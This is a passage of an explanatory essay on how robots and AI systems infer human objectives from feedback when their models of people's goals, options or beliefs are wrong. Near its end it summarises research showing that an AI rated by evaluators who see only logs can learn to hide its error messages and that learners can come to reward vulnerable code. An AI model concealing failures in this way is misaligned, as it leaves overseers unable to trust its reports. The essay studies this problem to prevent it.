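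Each company got its percentages by calibrating its kit on 1,000 people known to have the disease and 1,000 known not to. Galileo similarly checked his telescope by reading flags on approaching ships and inscriptions on distant buildings before he turned it on Jupiter. Sober also asks how much the new patient's result should change the estimated error rates. It should hardly change them after 2,000 subjects, though it should change them considerably if there had been only two. Likewise, a robot that estimated β from thousands of choices in tasks with known goals should not revise it much because of one odd push.

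In the cup example, the push had a likelihood of 0 if F and A were both true, 0.4 if only F was false, and 0.05 whenever A was false. The push therefore favours a missing objective if A is true and favours neither side if A is false. Whether or not A is true, the push does not count in favour of F, and this holds for any priors. Whether it counts for or against A depends on whether F is true. But the 0.4 is an average over the possible missing objectives, and Sober admits that the weights in such an average often have no objective basis. Comparing only named wishes, such as a low cup, avoids the need for these weights. It shows which of the named wishes the push supports best, but leaves out those nobody has named.

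For hypotheses with adjustable numbers in them, Sober turns to the Akaike information criterion, which estimates how well a model will predict new data. It rewards fit and penalises complexity. In one form, the score is the natural logarithm of the data's probability at the best setting of the adjustable numbers, minus how many of those numbers there are. Suppose the woman has had twenty chances to push the arm and pushed it down eighteen times. The robot starts from the objective of economical movement with β = 3, and can repair its model in various ways:

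| Repair | Adjustable numbers | Log probability of the data | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −108.0 | −108.0 |
| Let β vary (she is unreliable) | 1 | −13.9 | −14.9 |
| Add a weight for low cups | 1 | −6.5 | −7.5 |
| Add a constant tendency to press down unintentionally | 1 | −6.5 | −7.5 |

The general hypothesis that she is unreliable fits her pushes poorly, because even at β = 0 she should push only half the time. The hypothesis that she wants cups kept low fits much better. But the hypothesis that she is unreliable in a suitably specific way fits equally well, and more pushes of the same kind won't distinguish the two. Sober accepts that holism is right about ties like this. He compares them to the choice between the hypothesis that you are looking at a page and the hypothesis that you are looking at a salami that an evil demon has made look like a page. The sensible pair of planner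 and reward function is tied in the same way with the pair that has both signs flipped.

### Saving the objectives by blaming the person

Dietrich and Honenberger distinguish two forms of Duhem's problem. In the logical form, one knows only that a hypothesis and an auxiliary together predicted something that didn't happen. They think Duhem was right that this gives no reason to blame one more than the other. In the epistemic form, one also knows something about how well supported each assumption is, and scientists solve such problems every day. Every proposed solution has used this knowledge, whether as priors or as error rates from calibration. They consider Mayo's approach among the most promising because it examines each assumption separately from the test that failed.

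A robot that calls the woman's push a mistake either adds knowledge of this kind or assumes something it doesn't know. Philosophers call an auxiliary hypothesis ad hoc if someone introduces it, without independent support, to reconcile a theory with evidence against it. When Michelson and Morley's experiments seemed to contradict the theory that light travels through an ether, FitzGerald and Lorentz proposed electrical effects of exactly the size needed to explain the results. Karl Popper complained that this "merely served to restore agreement between theory and experiment". But astronomers also proposed Neptune to remove an anomaly, and they were right. Gershman concludes that "ad hoc" is just a label for auxiliaries that have a low prior probability and make the evidence very probable, and that good auxiliaries differ from bad ones only in those two probabilities.

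Gershman also says that a reasoner is hard to refute when it strongly believes the central hypothesis and has a supply of auxiliary hypotheses that would each make the anomaly nearly certain. People seem to reason this way from early childhood. In one experiment, four-year-olds who saw a cause work only some of the time inferred that something hidden was blocking it. An AI with a detailed psychological model of its user has a similar supply of hypotheses. She may have been tired, distracted or mistaken about the arm, and some combination of these will fit almost any push.

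Under Bayes' theorem, making excuses for F does lower its probability. In Strevens's idealised case, the odds on F are multiplied by the probability of the excuse, given F. If the robot explains four surprising pushes by four unrelated lapses, each with a probability of 40 per cent, the odds on F start at 9 to 1 and fall to 3.6, 1.44, 0.58 and 0.23 to 1, so the probability of F drops from 0.9 to 0.19. But if the robot attributes all four to one standing fault, with the same probability of 40 per cent, the odds are multiplied by 0.4 only once, and the probability of F stays at 0.78 whether there are four pushes or four hundred. Designers should therefore worry most about sweeping charges such as "she is irrational", because they cover every future surprise without lowering the probability of F any further.

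A case from genetics illustrates a respectable way to rescue a theory. In 1905 Lucien Cuénot reported that crosses between hybrid yellow mice produced yellow and non-yellow offspring in a ratio of about 2.55 to 1, where Mendel's theory predicted 3 to 1. He also could not breed a pure yellow line. W. E. Castle and C. C. Little saved the theory by rejecting the unstated assumption that all embryos were equally likely to survive. They proposed that embryos which inherited the yellow factor from both parents died. This would also make litters smaller, and Cuénot's crosses had produced fewer young.

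We could hold a robot to the same standard before it discounts a push. If the person pushed wrongly because she misjudges how the arm moves, she should also miss when the target is marked and everyone knows what she is aiming for. She should also often try to lift the cup again when it ends up low by accident. If she hits the marks and leaves the cup where it is, the explanation has failed. An explanation with no consequences beyond the original push gives the robot no reason to keep its objectives, and the robot should record the push as unexplained.

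The evidence for her fault must also not depend on F. A log of earlier corrections that the robot judged clumsy is therefore unsuitable, as is a β estimated from them, because she may have wanted low cups all along. Her record on marked targets does not depend on F, but it doesn't show whether the fault was present that day. To judge that, the robot needs some sign from the occasion itself, such as her looking away.

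A wish that the robot proposes to explain a push also needs evidence other than that push. If the woman wants cups kept low, she should also push the arm down when it carries a different cup by a different route, and she should leave it alone once it travels low.

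## Can an AI tell that none of its objectives fits the feedback?

The calculations with F and A assumed that the robot assigned a probability to "she wants something outside my objective space". Most reward learners don't include that possibility. They start with a set of objectives and divide all the probability among them, so evidence against one objective only shifts probability to the others.

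In the kitchen example, this makes the robot more confident in a wrong objective with each push. With β fixed at 3, the robot's odds that the woman wants economical movement rather than distance from the laptop rise 20-fold with each downward push. After three pushes, it is 99.99 per cent sure that she wants economical movement, although she would hardly ever push like that if she did.

### Belief gathers on the least bad objective

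Statisticians have proved that this happens quite generally. They measure how far a candidate is from the truth by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average amount, per observation, by which the logarithm of the true probability exceeds the logarithm of the candidate's probability. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) states that, for a finite list of candidates, belief concentrates on the one with the smallest divergence even if the truth is not on the list. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* proves a similar theorem for much larger spaces.

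Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, give the approximate speed. After n observations,

P(θ | data) ≈ P(θ) × exp(−n × (d(θ) − d*)),

where d(θ) is the divergence of θ and d* is the smallest divergence in the space. If the woman wants low cups and chooses with β = 3, the divergence is about 6 for economical movement and 9 for distance from the laptop. The difference is 3, and exp(−3) is about 1/20, which is the factor by which each push reduces the odds on the laptop. Only the difference matters. With divergences of 0 and 3, the robot would have ended up with the same beliefs, although one of its objectives would then have been exactly right.

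The closest candidate may be a poor one. Gelman and Shalizi warn that it may not be close in the ways that matter to the user, and may not even give the best predictions. If two candidates are equally close, the AI's belief can swing between them forever.

Adding a "none of the above" hypothesis would require estimating the probability of a push given some unlisted wish, which nobody could do in the cup example. Gelman and Shalizi add that even if one could calculate that probability, including the hypothesis would generally change the other probabilities substantially.

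### Letting β vary

Another approach keeps the list of objectives fixed and measures how well the best of them explains what the person did. Researchers first used β for this to predict where people would walk. A β of 0 traditionally describes an irrational person, who chooses at random. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) proposed interpreting it as a sign that the robot's model explains the person's motion badly. Their robot was a small drone flying through a room where someone was walking. While the walker heads straight for a goal in the drone's model, β rises and the drone predicts a narrow path. If the walker steers around a coffee spill that isn't in the model, β falls and the prediction spreads out, so the drone keeps further away.

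Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to simulated drones. When the drone's model left out a spill, the drone that estimated β almost always kept a safe distance and arrived sooner than drones with β fixed at 0.05 or 10. When the drones didn't know the walker's goal, the one that estimated β was no safer than the others but several seconds faster. When the model was complete, all three did about equally well.

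The drone only had to stay out of the way, whereas a robot that learns objectives also has to decide what to conclude from the feedback. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, adapted the idea to physical corrections, and Bobu and colleagues extended it to demonstrations in 2020. In the general method, the robot keeps a probability for every pair of an objective θ and a value of β, and updates them together:

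P(θ, β | push) = P(push | θ, β) × P(θ, β) / [sum of the same product over all pairs]

Suppose the kitchen robot considers β values of 0, 1 and 3 and starts with equal belief in all six pairs. After one downward push, its beliefs are:

| Objective | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economical movement | 42.8% | 10.2% | 0.2% | 53% |
| Distance from the laptop | 42.8% | 4.1% | 0.01% | 47% |

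For each objective, the robot looks up the most probable β. If this is below some threshold for every objective, the robot raises a flag, because none of the objectives it considers explains the push. Here the most probable β is 0 in both rows, so the robot raises the flag for any positive threshold.

The robot's beliefs about her objective have barely changed. With β fixed at 3, the push made it 95 per cent sure that she wanted economical movement, but now it is 53 per cent sure, close to the even odds it started with. This is because a push carries no information at β = 0, so a robot that is certain that β = 0 keeps its prior. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot could then stop and ask for clarification, or dismiss the correction and carry on. Dismissing it avoids learning something false, but the robot will still carry the cup too high.

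If the designers add keeping the cup low to the robot's list of objectives, the best β for that objective is 3, the highest value available. The woman hasn't changed, so the estimate of β depends on the list as well as on her.

Comparing the rows also requires fixing the size of the weights. In the Boltzmann formula, the reward is always multiplied by β, so doubling every weight in θ and halving β changes nothing. For example, a reward difference of −2 with β = 3 gives exp(−6), and so does a difference of −4 with β = 1.5. If weights could have any size, a low β for one objective and a high β for another might describe equally good fits. Bobu and colleagues therefore consider only weights whose squares add up to 1, such as (1, 0) or (0.6, 0.8).

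This makes the values comparable within one robot, but they still depend on the units of the features. Recording height in centimetres instead of metres would make the best β for the height objective 100 times smaller. A threshold from one robot can't simply be reused on another, and Bobu and colleagues recommend setting it using a few simulated demonstrations.

### Trials with a robot arm

Bobu and colleagues illustrated the method with three demonstrations of moving a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's possible objectives were 19 weightings of efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop, and β could take nine values from 0.01 to 100.

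| Demonstration | Belief about the objective | Most probable β |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect: computed path that stays close to the table | Concentrated on the right one | The highest |
| Noisy: a person's attempt at the same thing | Favours the right one, less sharply | Moderately high |
| Missing feature: computed path that stays away from the person's body | Spread almost evenly | The lowest |

The last demonstration was optimal for its purpose, so its low β had nothing to do with human error.

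Twelve people then demonstrated how to keep the cup away from the laptop. Ten of their demonstrations produced a high β for the right objective, and the other two came too close to the laptop. When the robot combined all 12, it still identified the right objective, but the best β was about 1, compared with 100 for one of the good demonstrations alone. When participants kept the cup away from their own bodies instead, β was low for every objective, as it should have been.

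The robot had trouble recognising that people wanted the cup kept close to the table, even though it had a feature for this. The feature added up the cup's distance from the table over the whole path, so the best possible path dropped to the table at once and stayed there. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which fits the ordinary meaning of "close to the table" but made their individual demonstrations look noisy. The robot needed all 12 demonstrations to recognise the objective clearly.

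For corrections, the full calculation is too slow to run while someone is pushing. Bobu and colleagues used a shortcut based on wasted effort. The robot works out how the push changed each feature, finds the gentlest push that would have made the same change, and sets

β = k / (2 × (effort of the actual push − effort of the gentlest push)),

where effort is the squared size of the push and k is its number of dimensions, which is 7 for an arm with seven joints. If the actual effort is 10 and the gentlest push needs 9, β is 3.5. If the gentlest push needs only 2, β is about 0.44. A person who wants the cup low will push more or less straight down. If she pushes mostly sideways and the cup happens to sink a little, she probably wasn't trying to change its height.

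To learn which values of β to expect, the researchers asked 12 people to correct a particular feature, then estimated β with that feature either included in the robot's list or left out. On average, β was significantly higher when the feature was included. The robot uses these data to convert each β into a probability that its features explain the push, and it learns less from the push when that probability is lower.

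A user study with 12 participants tested this. The robot carried a cup too high in two tasks and held it at the wrong angle in two others. In each pair, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Every participant corrected both a robot that estimated β and one with a fixed β, without knowing how either worked. When the feature was missing, the robot that estimated β ended up significantly closer to the desired path (p = 0.001), and its weights changed less along the way. When the robot had the feature, the two methods did about equally well.

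In the questionnaires, participants reported significantly less unintended learning by the robot that estimated β, but they did not rate it significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This is expected, because the method keeps the robot from drawing false conclusions but doesn't identify what the person wants. Participants had to pretend to some extent, because the experimenters showed them the desired path before each task. This made the results measurable, but the study didn't test people who push a robot for their own reasons.

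*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to robots that help a person steer a robotic arm. In one test, someone steered towards a goal that was missing from the robot's list. The movement fit neither of the two known goals well, but it fit one better than the other, and the ordinary belief in that goal quickly rose to 1. A robot that shared control according to this belief would have left the user with none. Zurek and colleagues instead gave the user a share of control equal to 1/β, capped at 1, using the β of the most likely goal. The user has a quarter of the control at β = 4 and all of it at β = 1 or below.

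A study of 11 people using a simulated robot arm compared this method with a standard assistance method. On tasks unknown to the robot, the new method led to significantly less error and effort, mainly because the robot stopped interfering, and users did about as well as with no assistance. On a known task, the two methods did about equally well. Handing back control is a reasonable response to a low β whether the robot lacks the goal or the user is steering badly.

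### Whose fault is a low β?

An AI can't tell from a low β alone what to do next time, because the person may have acted irrationally or none of the AI's objectives may fit the feedback. Researchers still interpret β both ways. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a single β in the classic way, as how rationally a person pursues an objective, then gives each feature its own β to represent how much care the person took over it. Bobu also co-wrote the papers that treat β as the robot's confidence in its objectives.

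Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a faulty objective space from a faulty Boltzmann model. Zurek and colleagues note that an extremely noisy user with a known goal might appear to be pursuing a new one. A low β is therefore evidence against F and A together, but it doesn't show which is wrong.

Suppose another robot knows about height but not about laptops. It shows the woman 100 pairs of paths, one high and one low, and supposes that she wants cups low, which makes the low path worth 1 unit more to her. She picks the low path 70 times. If her 30 other choices were errors, the best β is the one that gives the low path a probability of 70 per cent:

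exp(β) / (exp(β) + 1) = 0.7, so β = ln(70/30), or about 0.85.

But perhaps a laptop lay under the low path in exactly those 30 pairs, and she doesn't want a cup of tea above it. Then she made no errors, and the robot's objective is missing a feature.

| | Low choices in the 70 pairs without a laptop | Low choices in the 30 pairs with one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected if she errs at random | 49 | 21 | 70 |
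| Expected if she avoids the laptop | 70 | 0 | 70 |

A robot that keeps only the total cannot tell these apart, even if it asks for another 100 choices of the same kind. It could easily do so if it also recorded which choices were exceptions. If she had made 30 errors at random, the chance of their falling on exactly the 30 pairs with a laptop would be about 1 in 3 × 10²⁵.

### Checking the exceptions for a pattern

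Gelman and Shalizi recommend checks of this kind for statistical models in general. Such models usually rest on the assumption that whatever they leave unexplained is patternless noise. One can test that assumption by looking for patterns in the residuals, which are the differences between the model's predictions and what happened. The test needs no rival model, so a robot can discover that its objectives are inadequate before anyone has thought of a better objective.

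A posterior predictive check simulates many new data sets from the fitted model and compares some summary of them with the same summary of the real data. With β = 0.85, simulations of the 100 choices usually produce between 61 and 79 low ones. She made 70, so the model passes, but it was almost certain to, because the robot chose β to match that total. In the 30 pairs with a laptop, the simulations usually produce between 16 and 26 low choices. She made none, so the model fails this check. Gelman and Shalizi, who like Mayo want tests to be severe, therefore advise choosing summaries that are sensitive to the errors that would do the most damage.

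A robot without a laptop feature can't sort its data by laptops unless it has kept the camera images. Other checks don't require it to know what is missing:

- **Order.** If the laptop lay there during 30 consecutive pairs, all the exceptions come in one block. The sequence of choices then has at most three unbroken runs of the same answer. Thirty random errors among 100 choices would produce about 43 runs on average.
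- **Repetition.** The robot can show her the same pair twice in the same scene. If she errs independently 30 per cent of the time, she will give the same answer twice in only 58 per cent of cases (0.7² + 0.3²). If she is avoiding the laptop, she will do so nearly every time.

The kitchen robot's data would fail such a check. Although β = 0 was the best explanation available, 20 downward pushes in a row would be a one-in-a-million event at that value.

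Gelman and Shalizi describe how checks like these changed their research on American voters. Their first model assumed that income had the same effect on people's votes in every state. When they plotted its predictions against survey averages, they saw that it didn't, so they let the effect vary by state. The gap between how rich and poor people voted was much wider in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. After the 2008 election they wanted to study ethnic groups as well, and found that the improved model didn't fit either. They never calculated the probability that any of these models was true.

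With enough data, almost any model, including the Boltzmann model, will show some systematic misfit. Gelman (2007), in *Comment*, treats model checking as a way to explore how a model differs from the data, since we already know the model is wrong. The useful question for a robot is whether the misfit is large enough to change what it should do.

Searching for patterns also produces false alarms. A robot that sorts the woman's choices by 1,000 irrelevant properties, such as the colour of the cup or the day of the week, should expect about ten to look significant at the 1 per cent level by chance. It should test any pattern it finds on new choices. If the robot already has a candidate for the missing feature, it can also compare models with and without that feature. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) does this for paired comparisons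 such as sports results, where a model could easily omit home advantage. The paper takes data that depend on two such features, fits models that include both, one or neither, and proposes a measure for comparing their fit.

Even a genuine pattern doesn't prove that the woman wants something the robot has left out. Perhaps the laptop's raised screen hid part of the low path, and she chose the high one because she couldn't see where the low one led. The exceptions would then fall on the same 30 pairs, and she would repeat them just as reliably. Residual checks can rule out random error, but people's systematic errors also leave patterns. The robot can now investigate a much narrower question about how the laptop affects her choices.

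### Larger objective spaces hide the misfit

Giving the robot many more features makes it more likely that the right objective is in the space, but also that a wrong one will explain any given push well, with a high β. Bobu and colleagues suggest that this may be their method's biggest limitation.

It happened in their own experiment with only three features. Participants again kept the cup away from their bodies, an objective the robot could not represent, but started from a different position. Some of their paths also stayed well clear of the laptop, and the robot concluded from one of these, with a high β, that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Other participants took the shortest way around their own bodies and ignored the laptop, and β was low for one such path. When the robot combined all 12 demonstrations, the laptop objective was slightly ahead but β remained low.

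Varied feedback can therefore reveal a misfit that a single demonstration would not, because a wrong objective that explains one path will usually fail to explain another. A robot with a richer space of objectives needs much more of this feedback, and no amount would be enough for a robot that can consider every reward function.

A recent method tries to avoid such correlations when collecting feedback. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, point out that dragging a robot's arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture, and the person could have wanted any of these changes. In their method, the robot repeats the same movement while the person rearranges the objects around it until the movement is acceptable. Since the movement never changes, preferences about speed or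 posture can't explain the rearrangement.

They tested this in a scene with a cup beside the laptop, where the robot only had to avoid the laptop. None of their four learning models identified the laptop as the object to avoid when trained on corrections to the arm. All four learned to avoid the area where both objects had stood. One of the four learned roughly the right preference when trained on edits that moved the laptop away. That model relied on a hand-built description of where each object was relative to the robot's hand, so its designers had already supplied much of the relevant knowledge. The researchers also made all the edits themselves and have yet to run a user study. The method assumes that people move the object they care about, so someone who moved the cup by mistake would mislead the robot just as a clumsy push would.

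## What if the AI misread the situation, or the person did?

When the laptop's screen hid part of the low path, the woman wanted something the robot could represent and chose sensibly given what she could see. The error was in O, the robot's assumptions about what she did, which options she had and what she knew. The Bayesian calculation for the cup used a single prior for all three, but they fail for different reasons and leave different evidence.

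Steinhardt and Evans (2017), in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a learner can misunderstand a person's actions, the information they have or their long-term plans. Mistakes about actions include misrecognising what someone did and assuming they had options they didn't. Any of these three kinds of mistake can distort the values the learner infers while hardly affecting its predictions. For example, if someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100, a learner that thinks they enjoy boring tasks will still predict the first 99 days correctly.

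### Acts that the AI records wrongly

The robot's sensors measure force on the arm, and a program turns the measurements into a label such as "push down". If the woman stumbles and grabs the arm, the measurements are right but the label is wrong.

Sometimes even a careful observer couldn't tell which label is right. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a film of two pilots, one of whom hits back by reflex when attacked. Whether the blow reveals anything about his values depends on what went on in his mind just before it, and philosophers and neuroscientists could disagree about that. If an off-the-shelf program labels the blow an action, it builds one disputed answer into the learner's data. The learner can't correct this by watching more film, because film doesn't show mental processes.

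### Options that the person never had

The Boltzmann formula divides by a sum over all the options a person had, so the robot needs the right list. Suppose its designers have added height to its features, and the arm is about to carry the cup over the laptop. The woman wants to prevent this. Swinging the arm sideways would be worth 3 units to her, and lowering the cup early, so that it stops short of the laptop, would be worth 1. An open cupboard door blocks the sideways swing, so she pushes down. For someone who simply wanted the cup low, pushing down would be worth 2 and swinging sideways nothing. With β = 3 and even odds between the two objectives, the robot's conclusion depends on whether it has noticed the door:

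| What the robot assumes | P(push down) if she cares about the laptop | P(push down) if she wants a low cup | Belief that she wants a low cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| She could have swung the arm sideways | 0.25% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| The door was in the way | 95% | 99.8% | 51% |

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives an example from a supermarket. Flashy packaging draws a shopper's attention to the more expensive of two packs of peanuts, and the shopper buys it without noticing the other. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packs infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

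They classify such errors by how the robot's list of options differs from the real one, and by whether the best option on either list was open to the person. To compare the classes, they simulated people demonstrating routes across four grids containing lava. They generated 24 pairs of lists for each class. They measured regret against what the robot would have earned with the right list, so regret can be negative. The table gives the average for each class.

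| | Robot's list omits real options | Robot's list adds unavailable options | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best option was open to the person | 0.04 | −0.04 | −0.001 |
| Best option was only on the robot's list | Impossible | 0.23 | 2.06 |

The median regret was 0 in every class, so the error often made no difference to the robot's performance. The high average in the last cell comes from a few cases with very high regret, up to 24.7. In one such case, the person had only two routes, both through lava, and picked the slightly less bad one. The robot's list omitted the route the person had rejected and included shorter, safer ones the person could not take. The chosen route therefore looked like the worst available, and the robot concluded that the person liked both lava and long journeys.

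If the person would make the same choice from either list, swapping the lists turns any loss into an equal gain, as Freedman and colleagues proved. This is why the first two numbers in the top row cancel out.

If the person does something that isn't on the robot's list, the robot can immediately tell that the list is wrong, and Freedman and colleagues recommend that it fall back on some safe behaviour. They also suggest erring towards a long list, which makes the worst class less likely. But a longer list would not have helped with the peanuts or the cupboard door, where the robot's list was already too long. *I Know What You Meant* (2020) recommends nearly the opposite, comparing a demonstration only with the person's other demonstrations and small variations on them, which the person could almost certainly have produced.

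A short list has a drawback too. If the woman could have swung the arm sideways but pushed down instead, her push was strong evidence that she wanted the cup low, and a robot whose list left out the sideways swing would stay at 51 per cent. Still, the short list seems safer where people often overlook the best option or can't manage it, which is likely with a heavy robot arm. Freedman and colleagues' averages can't show whether it is safer there, because the researchers mostly drew their lists at random and, as they acknowledge, real people's options don't vary like that.

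### Acting on a false belief

Suppose someone walks to a café that has already closed. Steinhardt and Evans point out that a learner might infer the person wanted a walk if it assumes they knew the café was closed. Someone who takes a drug that is widely known not to work may believe it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want one of its side effects. People can also know more than the learner does, which may make a sensible plan look irrational.

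Suppose the woman in the kitchen wants economical movement and would lose 10 units if the lamp broke, and the robot knows both. She loses 2 units by pushing the arm down. If she thinks the cup has an even chance of hitting the lamp, pushing is worth 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3 units more than leaving the arm alone, and at β = 3 she pushes 99.99 per cent of the time. The robot can see that the cup will miss the lamp. If it assumes that she sees this too, it gives the push a probability of 1 in 400. It might then decide that she is careless and lower its estimate of β, or decide that she likes low cups. Both conclusions would be wrong, because F and A are true and only O is false.

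In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built a learner that assigns a probability to every combination of a person's preferences, beliefs (which may be false), hyperbolic discounting and random error. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) as much as an immediate one, where a larger k means a steeper discount. Someone with this bias may take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

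In one of their invented cases, a diner takes the longer of two routes to a vegetarian café. She may be avoiding a doughnut shop on the direct route because she knows it would tempt her. Or she may have set out for a noodle shop on the longer route, found it closed, and settled for the café. Both explanations fit her route. If the learner infers that she probably believed the noodle shop was open, it also infers that she likes noodles.

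Evans and colleagues asked 71 people to explain one of two such walks in their own words. For each walk, the learner's three leading kinds of explanation matched the participants', and both favoured false beliefs and plain preferences over temptation. In another test, a diner chose doughnuts twice and the café once. The learner put the probability that she preferred the café at 59 per cent, and 54 per cent of 50 participants thought she did. A learner that ignored temptation inferred that she preferred doughnuts. These results suggest that the learner interprets strangers' behaviour roughly as people do. The diners were invented, so the results can't show that either interpretation is right.

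People can also be wrong about how a machine responds to its controls. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, assume that people act almost optimally given their beliefs about the controls, and estimate those beliefs from tasks with known goals. One task isn't enough, because a belief that every button leads straight to the goal could explain the person's actions. Tasks with different goals rule out that explanation. In simulations, ordinary reward inference failed on demonstrators who misunderstood the controls, but succeeded once it used the beliefs estimated beforehand. Learning beliefs and rewards together worked much worse, which Reddy and colleagues connect to Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result.

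Twelve people then tried to land a spacecraft between two flags in a game. They often crashed, and the method found that their actions would have made more sense in a slower game. When a program replaced each command with one that had the effect the player seemed to expect, players succeeded significantly more often. Their average agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

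But this doesn't prove that the players held a false belief about the game's speed, since they may have known how fast it was and reacted too slowly. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people who understand a system perfectly may still plan with a simplified version of it, because planning with the real one takes too much thought. The assistance works in either case. The difference matters when deciding whether to explain the controls, because an explanation can correct a false belief but won't speed up reactions.

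People may also be wrong about the robot's abilities. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) proves that in some such cases, no reward function both looks adequate to the person and makes the robot behave as they expect.

When people compare short clips of behaviour, their choices also depend on what they think will happen next. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of someone who wants a robot on a grid to reach a treasure quickly. They wrongly believe that a robot leaving the left edge will reappear on the right, near the treasure, so they prefer clips in which it heads left. A learner that assumes the person understands the grid infers that they value something on the left.

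Marklund and Van Roy instead score each clip by the reward within it plus the reward the person expects afterward, and have the learner infer both. They prove that if the person's choices fit some consistent set of beliefs about the future, the inferred reward function expresses the right preferences even when those beliefs are false. This is partly because the person expects the same future reward from clips that end in the same place, so a choice between those clips depends only on the reward within each one.

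### A false belief, a bias or an odd value?

The woman may have pushed the arm down because she thought the cup would hit the lamp, because she misjudged how the arm moves, or because she likes low cups. One more observation could tell these apart: whether she pushes the arm down again the next day, when the lamp is in another room and the robot carries the cup along the same high route.

| Explanation of the first push | What she does when the cup is high | What she does if the cup ends up low |
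|---|---|---|
| False belief: she thought it would hit the lamp | Leaves the arm alone | Does not arise |
| Bias: she meant to swing it away from the laptop and misjudged the arm | Pushes, and the cup drops | Tries to lift it again |
| Odd value: she wants the cup low | Pushes it down | Leaves it there |

The result would be strong evidence but not conclusive, since she might misjudge the arm and not bother to lift the cup again.

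The test also works only if the robot has thought of the lamp. If she was actually worried about a vase on the same table, she will push again and leave the cup low, and the robot will wrongly conclude that she wants cups carried low. Even if she does want that, her reason may be a belief, such as that cups spill more when carried high. In that case, we would expect her to stop pushing when the cup is empty. Marklund and Van Roy make the same point about chess, where a player may often choose to capture the queen but values this only as a way to win.

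### Evaluators who see part of the work

Someone rating an AI's work may have to judge it from a summary, a log or a video. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) assume that evaluators choose according to the value they expect, given what they believe happened. If the learner assumes that the evaluators saw everything, it learns how good the work looks to them. In one example, an AI installs software and can hide error messages. An evaluator who isn't suspicious enough of an empty log will prefer a hidden failure to a visible one, so the AI learns to hide its failures.

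A learner that knows exactly what the evaluator believes can sometimes recover the right values, but not always. Suppose a clean installation and one with hidden error messages produce the same log, and the evaluator thinks each is equally likely. If the learner infers from her choices that the log is worth 5, it knows only that the two outcomes average 5. They could be worth 5 and 5, or 1 and 9. An AI that settled on 1 for the clean installation and 9 for the other would hide its errors.

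Lang and colleagues call this remaining freedom the ambiguity. It consists of all the changes to the values of outcomes that some reward function could produce and that cancel out in the evaluator's expectations, whatever she sees. In another of their examples, no such changes exist, so her choices determine the value of every outcome up to a constant. They also prove that without ambiguity, a small error in the learner's model of her beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values.

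Lang and colleagues tested this on four simulated cases. A learner that ignored the evaluator's limited view never found the best behaviour, while one that used the correct beliefs found it in three. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, because some ambiguity remained.

Their model gives the evaluator a probability for every possible course of events, which is unrealistic. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) instead assumes that evaluators think in terms of features and may be wrong about which are present. Its belief models specify the features the evaluator cares about, how strongly each is present in the AI's behaviour, and how strongly she believes it to be present in what she sees. They can also limit which values she might have.

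One of their examples concerns an evaluator who misses a security vulnerability in some code. Here is a simplified version with invented numbers, in which she values working code at 5, simplicity at 1 and a vulnerability at −10:

| Code | Features present | Features she notices | Her rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Works, simple | Both | 6 |
| B | Works | Works | 5 |
| C | Works, vulnerable | Works | 5 |
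| D | Works, vulnerable | Both | −5 |

Suppose the learner has only A, B and C. If it assumes she noticed everything, it compares B with C and concludes that vulnerabilities don't matter to her. If it accounts for her missing the vulnerability in C, it avoids this mistake but still can't determine what she thinks of vulnerabilities, because she has never knowingly rated one. Her ratings are consistent with any value for vulnerabilities, including a positive one, so the learner might reward vulnerable code.

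Adding D resolves the ambiguity. Given that she noticed this vulnerability, the learner can infer that its value must be −5 − 5 = −10, and so that C is really worth −5, although she rated it 5. Her mistake about C does no harm because the learner accounts for it.

A learner that ignores her beliefs does badly even with D. It sees two pieces of code with identical features but ratings of 5 and −5. The best compromise values vulnerabilities at −5, half the true figure, and treats what this leaves unexplained as random error. Her ratings were consistent with her beliefs, but her false belief about C makes her look unreliable.

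More generally, the ambiguity disappears if the evaluator thinks she sees enough different combinations of features across the examples. She doesn't have to judge every example correctly, but she must think each kind of flaw that could matter is present in at least one of them. If she can't recognise some kind of flaw, the AI can't learn from her ratings how bad she would think it was.

This assumes that the learner knows her belief model exactly. Lang and Forré relax this assumption with "belief model covering". A substitute model covers the true one if, for any values she might have, it can match both the worth of everything the AI might do and her rating of everything she might see. The substitute can use different features from hers. For example, if she thinks only of "vulnerabilities", a model with separate features for stolen passwords and corrupted files can cover hers by giving each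 a value of −10. If the substitute leaves no ambiguity, the learner can use it to recover her values without knowing the true model.

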